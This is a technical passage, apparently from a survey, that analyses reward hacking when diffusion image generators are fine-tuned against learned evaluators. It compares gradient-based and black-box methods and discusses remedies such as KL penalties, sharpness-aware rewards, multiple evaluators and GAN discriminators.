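In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient. They had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million user-written prompts, using these two methods and three others that rely only on scores. The three are their own large-scale version of DDPO; reward-weighted training, which gives more weight to high-scoring images from the original generator; and RAFT, which repeatedly retrains the generator on the best of its own latest images.

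Human raters then compared images from the models on 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. The scores below are for held-out user prompts.

| Method | Uses the gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Training hours | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | no | 0.845 | 5.918 | 12.1 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | no | 0.438 | 5.821 | 33.8 | 2 |
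| DRaFT | yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 8.4 | 3 |
| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 6.9 | 4 |
| RAFT | no | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5.5 (diverged) | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth. Zhang and colleagues also show over-detailed images with high-frequency noise from both gradient methods, the kind of flaw one would expect from following an input gradient.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. RAFT never uses the gradient and came last. DRaFT scored slightly lower than reinforcement learning and people liked it less, so the evaluator and the raters agree on that pair, and only the visible noise suggests exploitation. ReFL did score higher and look worse, but it had also raised the score much more, by 1.12 points over the original generator compared with 0.675 for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained each method until its reward levelled off,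 so their raters didn't compare reinforcement learning with an earlier ReFL model that had scored 0.845. The result therefore fits the claim about harm at equal score and the claim about speed equally well.

### What else differed between the methods

Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning also had restraints unrelated to gradient access. One was the clip range, which was set to 0.0001. The algorithm takes the ratio of each denoising step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Once that ratio has moved by more than the clip range in the favoured direction, moving it further does not increase the training objective.

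Clipping limits each update but not the total distance over many updates, so it can't prevent exploitation by itself. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) used the same clip range for DDPO and still found over-optimization. But the clip range can matter a lot in some set-ups. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-step image generator to reproduce the output of a 256-step one. When all the weights were trained, loosening the clip range from 0.0001 to 0.001 worsened FID from 22.2 to 29.8, and one of two runs lost most of its variety. With LoRA, the same change raised FID only from 19.0 to 20.0, which is within the variation between runs.

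The other restraint is a pretraining loss. Between reinforcement learning updates, Zhang and colleagues trained the generator to denoise real images, which keeps its output close to realistic pictures. They had picked these images from LAION-5B with the aesthetic predictor, so the training may also have contributed to the high aesthetic score. When they removed the loss, their model produced grainy artifacts and less realistic pictures, so grain of this sort is not a reliable sign that a method used the gradient.

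The lack of a pretraining loss could explain much of DRaFT's noise. ReFL had a pretraining loss, so its poor rank must have another cause, perhaps its much higher score.

*VARD* (2025) points to the same conclusion. It reports that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty resists reward hacking better than ReFL and DRaFT-1, but also better than the same reinforcement learning without the penalty. Its version of DRaFT-1 trained all the weights instead of a LoRA, which removed one of DRaFT's own restraints on reward hacking. Two years after Zhang and colleagues, Hong and colleagues still described the idea that gradient access makes exploitation worse as a hypothesis.

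### Speed

DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO on 45 animal prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' much larger experiment, it was only about 30% faster than reinforcement learning, measured in hours. Reinforcement learning converged in about 1,000 updates of 2,048 images each, or about 2 million images. DRaFT took about 4,000 updates, but the memory it needs for backpropagation limited each update to 384 images, so it used about 1.5 million.

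The size of the advantage also depends on which black-box method one picks as the opponent. DDPO learns from random perturbations at every denoising step and can't tell which of them improved the image. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, waste less of this information. For each prompt they generate two images from the same starting noise, adding a little randomness along the way so that details differ. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the two images and $\Delta R$ the difference between their rewards. They then train every denoising step to move in the direction

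$$\Delta R\,\Delta x ,$$

with a correction for the length of $\Delta x$. This always points from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one.

For small differences, $\Delta R\approx \nabla R\cdot\Delta x$. Leaving out the length correction, the average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R\,\Delta x]\approx C\,\nabla R,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}[\Delta x\,\Delta x^{\top}].$$

So the method estimates the evaluator's gradient without computing it, and multiplies it by a matrix $C$ that describes how the generator's images vary. In the earlier two-variable example, the raw gradient was (1, 5), which pointed mostly along the noise-like pattern. If the paired images vary in proportion to the variances of 1 and 0.0001, this method would move along (1, 0.0005).

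McAllister and colleagues then replaced $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ with the true gradient, computed by backpropagating through the reward models, and kept the rest of the method. The reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's answer when asked whether the image matches its caption. The scores below come from OneIG-Bench, a separate benchmark of how well images match their prompts.

| What the update uses | After 200 epochs | Best score |
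|---|---|---|
| Score differences between paired images | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| True gradient at the finished image | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| True gradient carried back through every sampling step | 66.69 | 68.78 |
| Flow-GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 71.06 | 79.56 |

Using the true gradient was no faster. Backpropagating it through the sampling steps did a lot of damage, much as it did for the full version of DRaFT. In this experiment, how the signal reached the generator's weights mattered far more than whether it was a gradient.

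An efficient black-box method can use a person's choices instead of a learned evaluator. One member of the team chose the better image in 3,200 pairs over about four hours, and the generator's output visibly changed in response. A gradient method could not have used these choices directly, because a person's judgment can't be differentiated.

The claim about speed therefore holds for DRaFT compared with DDPO on a small set of prompts. It isn't a general rule, because much of the gap came from DDPO's inefficient use of its scores.

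### Exploits that sampling would not find

In the earlier experiment, the best of 50 images averaged 6.11 on the aesthetic predictor, compared with 5.37 for ordinary images. If the scores of images for one prompt are normally distributed, the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is about 0.33 points. DNO, which uses the gradient to optimize the noise, reached 9.04, or 11 standard deviations above the mean. Under that normal distribution, a random draw would score that high about once in $10^{28}$ tries. The true distribution may have a fatter tail, but nobody would find such an image by drawing samples from the original generator.

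DDPO got further without a gradient. The supplement to *PRDP*, a 2024 paper on a related black-box method, compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 models trained with each method on the aesthetic predictor. The training used 45 animal prompts and 128,000 scored images. PRDP has a KL penalty with an adjustable weight $\beta$, and DDPO had none. HPSv2 and PickScore were held-out evaluators.

| Model | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
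|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, $\beta=0.1$ | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, $\beta=1$ | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, $\beta=10$ | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

Both held-out scores fell well below those of the original generator, and DDPO produced similar images whatever the prompt. PRDP with a weak penalty did the same. Clark and colleagues saw the same problems when they used DRaFT to train on this predictor. The predictor's score does not depend on the prompt, which explains the problems in every case.

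Reinforcement learning reaches such scores because each update moves the generator a little toward its higher-scoring images, and the next samples come from the updated generator. An image that the original generator would produce once in $10^{28}$ samples can become typical after enough small updates, none of which requires a rare sample. The scores a method can reach depend mainly on whether it can build on its own progress, which black-box methods can do.

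Black-box methods also produce strange textures. When McAllister and colleagues trained long enough with Flow-GRPO, grid-like patterns faded in and out of almost every image. The stripes were severe at epoch 830 and gone by epoch 835. Tighkhorshid and colleagues continued one of their reinforcement learning runs past its planned length. By epoch 35, after the generator had made only about 560 training images, structured artifacts had appeared that the reward didn't penalize. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) calls reward hacking a recurring problem for reinforcement learning on diffusion models, with a severe loss of variety among its worst effects.

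Searching over the starting noise can exploit a scorer without training anything. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) drew many noise vectors and kept those whose images scored highest under a scorer they call a verifier. As the search grew, the selected images drifted toward the verifier's biases and became less varied, an effect they named verifier hacking. Searching only near a starting vector reduced the loss of variety. However, black-box search can preserve more variety than gradient ascent. *Exploring Generative Adversarial Networks for Text-to-Image Generation with Evolution Strategies* (2022) found this when it compared an evolutionary search with gradient ascent on the same CLIP-style objective, using a GAN rather than a diffusion model.

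Some errors may still be out of reach without a gradient. An example is the steep ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ from the discussion of calibration. Policy-gradient learning tries out random perturbations, so it follows the slope of the average score around the current image. If the perturbations have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, averaging multiplies the ripple by

$$e^{-(10{,}000\,\sigma)^2/2}.$$

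At $\sigma=0.001$ this is $e^{-50}$, and the ripple has practically vanished. A gradient computed at a single image sees its full slope.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why they prefer reinforcement learning. But with the same random sampling, both methods estimate the same gradient on average. Random perturbations provide the smoothing, and a gradient method can get the same effect by averaging over noisy samples. Fine-tuning through the gradient already averages over prompts and starting noise. The methods should therefore differ most in what they can reach when someone optimizes a single image with a deterministic sampler, or optimizes its pixels directly. The best direct evidence comes from the fooling images, where evolution on individual pixel values did far worse than gradient ascent.

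### Choosing a common scale

To compare the harm two methods do, we first need to decide when they have optimized equally hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) faced this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label data, and trained smaller proxy reward models on that data. They then optimized against the proxies, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

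Their scale was the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-N this has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let $u$ be the share that an output beats. The best of N has density $Nu^{N-1}$ on this scale, where ordinary outputs have density 1, so if there are no ties

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Selecting the best of many samples changes the distribution little. The change is 2.9 units for the best of 50, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and only 12.8 for the best of a million.

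With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed these curves closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d).$$

With both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to achieve the same improvement and to over-optimize. At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty in training raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it worked much like early stopping.

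When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-N's gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak. Which method over-optimized more therefore depended on the choice of horizontal axis. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in language models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

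Gao and colleagues' study doesn't test the effect of gradient access, since both of its methods use only scores. Its scale, which is based on KL divergence, also works badly for methods that use the gradient. Pixel optimization and a search over the starting noise with a deterministic sampler each end in a single image, and the KL divergence of a single point from a continuous distribution is infinite.

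For a fine-tuned diffusion model the divergence is finite, but the probability of a finished image is intractable, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) notes. Adding up the denoising steps gives the divergence between whole denoising paths instead. *PRDP* proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{paths}}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{images}}+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{path given the image})\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}_{\text{images}} .$$

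Fine-tuning can change the path the model takes to an image, and the extra term counts this change as distance even if the finished images are the same. Best-of-N only selects among finished images, so the extra term is zero. Comparing distances over paths therefore makes any kind of fine-tuning seem to move further from the original model than selection does.

A more basic problem is that comparing methods at equal KL can hide the harm being measured. In the two-variable example, moving the mean of a variable with variance $v$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2/(2v)$ to the KL. Gaining one point of score along the raw gradient requires a KL of about 185, almost all of it from the noise-like pattern, while gaining the point mainly through saturation requires only 0.5. If both methods are limited to a KL of 0.5, the raw gradient gains only 0.05 points and leaves an image that looks normal. It therefore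 seems inefficient but harmless at equal KL, even though it ruins the image at equal score. For measuring harm, it is better to plot human judgement against the evaluator's own score than against KL.

### Comparisons at the same score

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* comes close to this design. It compares images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 models trained with different methods, all at an aesthetic score of about 7. DDPO and AlignProp, a gradient method similar to DRaFT, produced the same kind of saturation in style, background and sunlight. The paper's own method, TDPO, kept more variety at that score. Like DDPO, TDPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and it uses a second network to estimate rewards for intermediate denoising steps.

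The paper also plots held-out scores against the training score, using ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore as held-out evaluators for different runs. TDPO did better than both DDPO and AlignProp in all three plots. When DDPO updated its weights 100 times per epoch instead of twice, with a lower learning rate, it learned faster but over-optimized more in these plots. So the amount of over-optimization at a given training score can change a good deal without any change in gradient access.

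Other comparisons between black-box methods agree. At the same reward, Flow-GRPO had drifted more in style than McAllister and colleagues' method, and only Flow-GRPO produced the grids. Their explanation is that most of a Flow-GRPO update is random movement that doesn't affect the reward. This movement accumulates over hundreds of updates and can carry the images in any direction that doesn't lower the reward. A less precise optimizer could then do more damage per point of score. But variety fell about equally fast for both methods at equal reward, and image quality under McAllister and colleagues' method peaked around epoch 200, after which colours became steadily more saturated. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) likewise reports benchmark scores comparable to Flow-GRPO's from another form of reinforcement learning, whose images won up to 70% of quality comparisons when PickScore was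 the reward.

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Tighkhorshid and colleagues. They trained few-step generators with reinforcement learning and with direct backpropagation, using the same reward, starting weights and training budget. The reward was the similarity between the few-step generator's finished image and a slower generator's, measured either by CLIP alone or by four networks together. The table gives FID (lower is better) and its standard deviation across runs.

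| Generator | Reward | Before training | Backpropagation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | CLIP | 35.04 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 18.84 ± 2.01 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | Four networks | 35.04 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 18.60 ± 1.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 31.45 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 27.42 ± 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Four networks | 31.45 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 26.36 ± 0.78 |

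Reinforcement learning did better in every row, and clearly better with Stable Diffusion, where it had no KL penalty. Switching to four networks improved backpropagation by about 2 points in each case, but reinforcement learning by only 0.2 and 1.1. One would expect this if the gradient had been finding errors specific to CLIP, since an error must work on all four networks to get the full reward.

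But the comparison matches the methods on budget, not on score, and FID can't show whether backpropagation exploited CLIP or just learned little from it. Tighkhorshid and colleagues also note that the backpropagation runs used a deterministic sampler and cut the backward pass short to save memory. These differences matter because McAllister and colleagues found that the route of the gradient through the sampler can cause a 15-point loss by itself.

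*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning over-optimizes because its objective concentrates on a few high-scoring images, while backpropagation does so because the reward model's gradient is brittle. This is plausible, but the objective in backpropagation also favors a few high-scoring images, and the experiments so far don't separate the two causes.

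On current evidence, harm at equal score depends more on the regularization, update rule and sampler than on whether a method uses the gradient. The gradient itself could still add some harm. The one experiment that swapped only the gradient found a difference of about half a point on a prompt-matching benchmark, which might not detect fine noise.

### An experiment that would isolate the gradient

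McAllister and colleagues' method is a good starting point because it can use either kind of signal without other changes. A suitable experiment would train three versions of one generator, with the same prompts, random sampling, LoRA size and evaluator, and no other restraint:

- The black-box version moves along $\Delta R\,\Delta x$, using the measured difference in score.
- The gradient version moves along $\nabla R$, computed at the finished image.
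- The filtered version also computes $\nabla R$, but uses it only to predict the score difference, and moves along $(\nabla R\cdot\Delta x)\,\Delta x$.

The filtered version is meant to separate the effect of knowing the gradient from the effect of being free to move in any direction. It has full access to the gradient but, like the black-box version, moves only in directions in which the generator's own images differ.

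Each run would save a copy of the generator whenever its average score passed one of several fixed levels. People would then compare images from the three versions at the same score level, in pairs and in sets, and answer separate questions about noise, deformed objects and missing objects. Each version needs several runs, because two of Tighkhorshid and colleagues' runs with identical settings ended almost seven FID points apart.

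If the gradient only adds speed, the three versions will look equally good at every score level, and the gradient version will reach each level with fewer images. Giving the black-box version ten or a hundred times as many images would test whether it ever reaches the gradient version's highest scores and shows the same flaws. If the gradient version looks worse at equal score and the filtered version doesn't, the harm comes from moving outside the generator's normal variation, and a gradient method could avoid it by filtering. If both look worse than the black-box version, the likely cause is the ripple problem, in which the local slope predicts gains that the measured scores don't confirm. Running the whole test once with the aesthetic predictor and once with an evaluator that takes the prompt as input would show whether the answer depends on how easy the evaluator is to exploit.

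## Methods that make an evaluator harder to exploit

Black-box optimization also exploits evaluators, so repairing the gradient alone can solve only part of the problem. Some remedies change the gradient by retraining the evaluator or altering what the generator learns from it. Others limit how far the optimizer can go or add evaluators to catch what the first one misses.

### Training a classifier on attacked images

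Ordinary training lowers a classifier's average loss $L$ on its training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make with a small change:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\phi(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Each training step first perturbs the image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, following the input gradient to increase the loss. It then adjusts the classifier's weights $\phi$ so that the perturbed image gets its original label.

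This changes the gradient of the earlier classifier with one visible and one faint feature. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.02 can reverse the faint feature's averages of +0.01 and −0.01, so any weight on it now does harm. The visible feature's average falls only from 1 to 0.98. The best robust classifier therefore ignores the faint feature, and its gradient points entirely along the visible one. Ignoring the faint feature lowers accuracy on unattacked images from 98.7% to 84%.

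In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made pictures using only gradient steps on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with no smoothing penalty or generative model. For each category, they fitted a Gaussian to its photographs, drew a starting image from that distribution, and raised the category's probability while staying within a fixed distance of the starting image. The results were recognizable, although the classifier correctly labelled only 45% of ordinary photographs. The same procedure could fill in missing parts of a picture or turn a sketch into a realistic animal. Some of the realism probably comes from the starting images, which already have a category's typical colours and rough layout.

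These images had a better Inception score than those from BigGAN, a leading generator at the time (259 compared with 233), but a worse FID (36.0 compared with 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are "essentially adversarial examples" that transfer to the Inception classifier and make it very confident. So a robust classifier's gradient can produce changes that people recognize and still inflate another classifier's score.

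Classifier guidance needs a classifier that is robust on noisy images as well. Kawar, Ganz and Elad trained one in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They added the noise of a random denoising step to each training image, then attacked the noisy image, stopping as soon as the classifier made a mistake because a full attack on top of heavy noise could have overwhelmed it early in training. On 128-pixel ImageNet, replacing the ordinary classifier with the robust one lowered FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and raised precision from 0.78 to 0.82, but reduced recall from 0.59 to 0.56.

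A larger guidance scale also raises precision and lowers recall, so these figures can't show whether the gradient was better or just stronger. The human raters' preference for the robust classifier's images is more convincing, because both images in each pair shared a category and random seed.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to preference models than to classifiers. It assumes that a small change never alters the right answer. That is a safe assumption for a class label such as "goldfish", but a little grain or blur can make a picture worse. Adversarial training also needs a larger network and more labelled data, so researchers working on preference rewards have looked for ways to avoid it. Even if it worked, it would only cover changes up to size $\varepsilon$. An evaluator that gives high scores to very saturated pictures could keep doing so, because saturation is a large, visible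 change.

### Scoring an image by its worst neighbour

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the reward model's weights alone and change the gradient that the generator learns from. Their method, RSA-FT, credits an image with the lowest score found within a small distance $\rho$ of it:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta).$$

Close to $x$, the score is approximately $r(x)+\nabla r(x)\cdot\delta$. For a change of fixed length, the product $\nabla r\cdot\delta$ is lowest when $\delta$ points directly against the gradient. The worst-case step and the resulting score are therefore

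$$\delta^*=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|},\qquad \tilde r(x)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\| .$$

Flattening subtracts $\rho$ times the length of the score's gradient from an image's score. Suppose two images score 0.30 and 0.31, with gradients of length 1 and 5. With $\rho=0.01$, their flattened scores are 0.29 and 0.26, so the first image now ranks higher. Kim and Sim expect this to help because they suspect that the reward model departs from human judgement where its score is steep.

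To use this in training, one moves the finished image by $\delta^*$ and takes the reward model's gradient at the new position. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $r$, that gradient is approximately

$$\nabla r(x)-\rho\,H\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|},$$

which is also the gradient of $r-\rho\|\nabla r\|$. So the method penalizes steepness without calculating any second derivatives.

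Flattening can only help with errors whose slope changes over short distances. For a linear evaluator, $H$ is zero in the formula, so flattening leaves the gradient unchanged. With the earlier linear evaluator, which had 786,431 small mistakes, 98.7% of the gain would still come from error.

RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator's weights. It moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the reward most, computes the update there, and applies that update to the original weights. This is a version of sharpness-aware minimization, a technique for finding weights that still perform well after small changes.

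To test whether steepness is associated with exploitation, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked the average difference between $r$ and $\tilde r$, which they call sharpness. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, which they used as substitutes for true human preference. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run, and any quantity that rises steadily while PickScore falls will have a strong negative correlation with it.

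They then added RSA-FT to four reward backpropagation methods. The table gives each method's scores on the HPSv2 test prompts before and after adding RSA-FT. HPSv2.1 (multiplied by 100) is the training reward, and PickScore is held out. The untrained model scores 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with RSA-FT | PickScore | PickScore with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
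| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

AlignProp gained the most from RSA-FT. Plain AlignProp had lowered PickScore below the untrained model's level, but with RSA-FT it raised PickScore by about a point. Its ImageReward score rose from 0.03 to 0.53. But plain AlignProp had hardly raised even the reward it was training on, so its main problem may have been poor optimization. AlignProp often carries the gradient back through many sampling steps, which had made DRaFT's gradients explode. Moving the weights before each update might help with that whether or not the reward model has adversarial errors. ReFL and DRTune, which already optimized well, gained 0.17 and 0.01 in PickScore.

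With AlignProp, moving only the image raised the HPSv2.1 score to 30.98, and moving only the weights raised it to 31.56. Either part alone gave most of the benefit, so testing them separately doesn't settle the question.

The weakest point is the measure of success, because all three scores come from learned evaluators that may share errors. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, and the participants preferred RSA-FT, but the researchers say the study is too small for firm conclusions.

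### Stopping, shrinking and penalizing

The simplest way to limit an optimizer is to stop it, but this requires knowing when. Ban and colleagues had Gemini choose among saved checkpoints after each run. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* makes the decision during training. At fixed intervals, GPT-4o inspects new images for early signs of collapse, using a description of how each reward model's failures usually begin. If it finds any, training drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the inspections took 0.4% of the training budget. The approach depends on earlier examples of the failure, because the description comes from images of past collapses.

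Scaling down the fine-tuned weights, which worked best in Clark and colleagues' comparison, lets developers decide after training how strongly to apply the fine-tuning. But if an exploit and an improvement depend on the same weights, scaling weakens both.

A KL penalty restrains the generator throughout training, but it doesn't seem to change which exploits appear. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained generators by reinforcement learning with and without the penalty. It slowed the rise in reward, but once the runs had reached similar rewards, their images showed similar exploits. Preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and templates, while GenEval led to pictures with the requested objects and little or no background.

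This is a visual judgement about one training algorithm, without measurements, but the theory predicts it. With the penalty, the best distribution is the original generator's, reweighted by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If the original generator made two images equally often, their relative probability after training depends only on their rewards, so the penalty can't correct the reward model's errors in ranking them. Gao and colleagues' result for language models is consistent with this.

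The KL penalty rules out images that the original generator almost never made, such as those with strong noise patterns, but it also holds back real improvement. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, reinforcement learning raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty, but only to 21.84 with it. The paper adds that a weak penalty fails to prevent exploitation and a strong one stops the training from achieving much.

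### Penalizing only suspicious images

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that the image outscores on the training reward. It then subtracts the average of the shares the image outscores on two other evaluators, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 30% on the other two gets 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The roughly 10% of images with the highest values receive the penalty, and the rest are optimized for reward without it.

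GARDO's penalty measures the generator's distance from a reference model. GARDO also periodically replaces that model with the current generator, so that it stops penalizing earlier improvements. To preserve variety, it gives more weight to good images that differ from the others made for the same prompt.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They trained each model for 2,000 steps and used HPSv3 as a held-out evaluator. They measured variety as the average distance between images for the same prompt, using a network that doesn't depend on labels.

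| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety part | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and lost far less on HPSv3. It gained more on GenEval than training with the ordinary penalty, but did worse on HPSv3, ending below the untrained model. A fairer test would also continue the run with the ordinary penalty until it reached 0.95 on GenEval.

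With text-rendering accuracy as the reward, GARDO's accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, but the longer training again lowered the held-out score, HPSv3, from 9.75 to 9.51. Repeatedly moving the reference model may contribute to this decline, because it removes the fixed limit on the generator's total drift.

A counting task shows why one might accept that risk. He et al. trained models on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then tested them on prompts asking for ten. Accuracy was 1% before this training, 9% after GRPO with a strong KL penalty, 28% after GRPO without a penalty, and 38% after GARDO. In this task, the penalty mostly limited a real improvement in counting.

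The selection can detect an error only when the evaluators' scores differ. If the training reward and both comparison evaluators give the same oversaturated picture high scores, the selection accepts it as trustworthy.

### How much several evaluators help

Training on the average of several evaluators should weaken errors that only one of them makes. Suppose there are $K$ evaluators that agree on the quality part of the gradient. Each also has an error part of length $e$, and any two error parts have a cosine similarity of $\kappa$. The error in their average gradient then has squared length

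$$e^2\Big(\kappa+\frac{1-\kappa}{K}\Big).$$

In the earlier example, the error part had a length of 8.9 and the quality part a length of 1. Averaging four such evaluators with unrelated errors halves the error part, but error still accounts for 95% of the score gained by a gradient step. Reducing that share to 50% would take 79 evaluators. If their errors have a similarity of 0.5, the share can't fall below 97.5%, however many evaluators are averaged.

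Combining evaluators that measure different things can reduce exploitation more than averaging similar ones. Liang and colleagues found that adding HPSv2.1 to GenEval kept the requested objects and restored the backgrounds. The combination also slowed progress on each reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together reached 0.92 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPSv2.1, compared with 0.98 and 0.364 when each was the only reward. The exploits appeared later and were milder, but they still became dominant if training continued long enough, so Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping.

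A weighted sum can also hide a loss on one evaluator behind a large gain on another. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* aims for images that do well on all evaluators. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every evaluator and higher on at least one. For each prompt, the original generator makes 50 images, and those that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier. Training then pulls the scores of dominated images toward the frontier. It matches these images to frontier points by optimal transport, which keeps the total squared distance between matched points small.

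The paper attributes exploitation to the use of one target score for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. In the usual loss, $C-\sum_k w_k r_k$, however, that target is the constant $C$, which does not affect the gradient. The new loss probably helps because it reaches zero once an image matches the scores of a frontier image, which the original generator could make, so raising the scores further brings no benefit. A later stage of training weakens this protection because it takes its targets from the best images in the current batch, whose scores can keep rising.

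The quality of the evaluators also mattered. The paper counts CLIP and HPS as weak because they matched human choices 60% and 73% of the time on two datasets. It counts two newer evaluators, ICT and HP, as strong because they reached 88%. One of the datasets and the ICT evaluator come from earlier work by the same lead author. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7% and lowered the HP score by 4%. The GPT-4o inspections therefore remove weak evaluators during training, leaving only ICT and HP at the end.

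Ten people compared the resulting images with those from other methods on 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto-based method's images to the untrained generator's 76% of the time, to those from training on a weighted sum of all four evaluators 80% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time. The weighted sum apparently did worse than HP alone despite including three more evaluators, so adding evaluators can hurt if the new ones are poor. The Pareto-based method trains through the evaluators' gradients, as DRaFT does, so these results also show that a gradient method can produce images people prefer.

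### An evaluator that learns from its own exploitation

A fixed evaluator makes the same mistake each time it sees the same exploit. A generative adversarial network (GAN) retrains its evaluator as the generator learns. The evaluator, called a discriminator, learns to tell reference images from generated ones, while the generator learns to raise the discriminator's score. With $D(x)$ for the discriminator's probability that $x$ is a reference image, it maximizes

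$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

For any one image, setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_\theta(x)} .$$

An exploit therefore becomes less effective as more generated images contain it. If a texture occurs in 20% of generated images but only 1% of reference images, and the discriminator bases its score on that texture alone, images with the texture score 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05.

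In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns through the discriminator's input gradient, so GAN training is reward backpropagation against an evaluator that keeps changing. BigGAN was trained this way and reached an FID of 7.4, which Santurkar and colleagues could not match by following the gradient of a fixed classifier. The two methods differ in many other ways, but GANs show that the gradient of a learned evaluator can lead to realistic images when the evaluator is also trained on the generated images.

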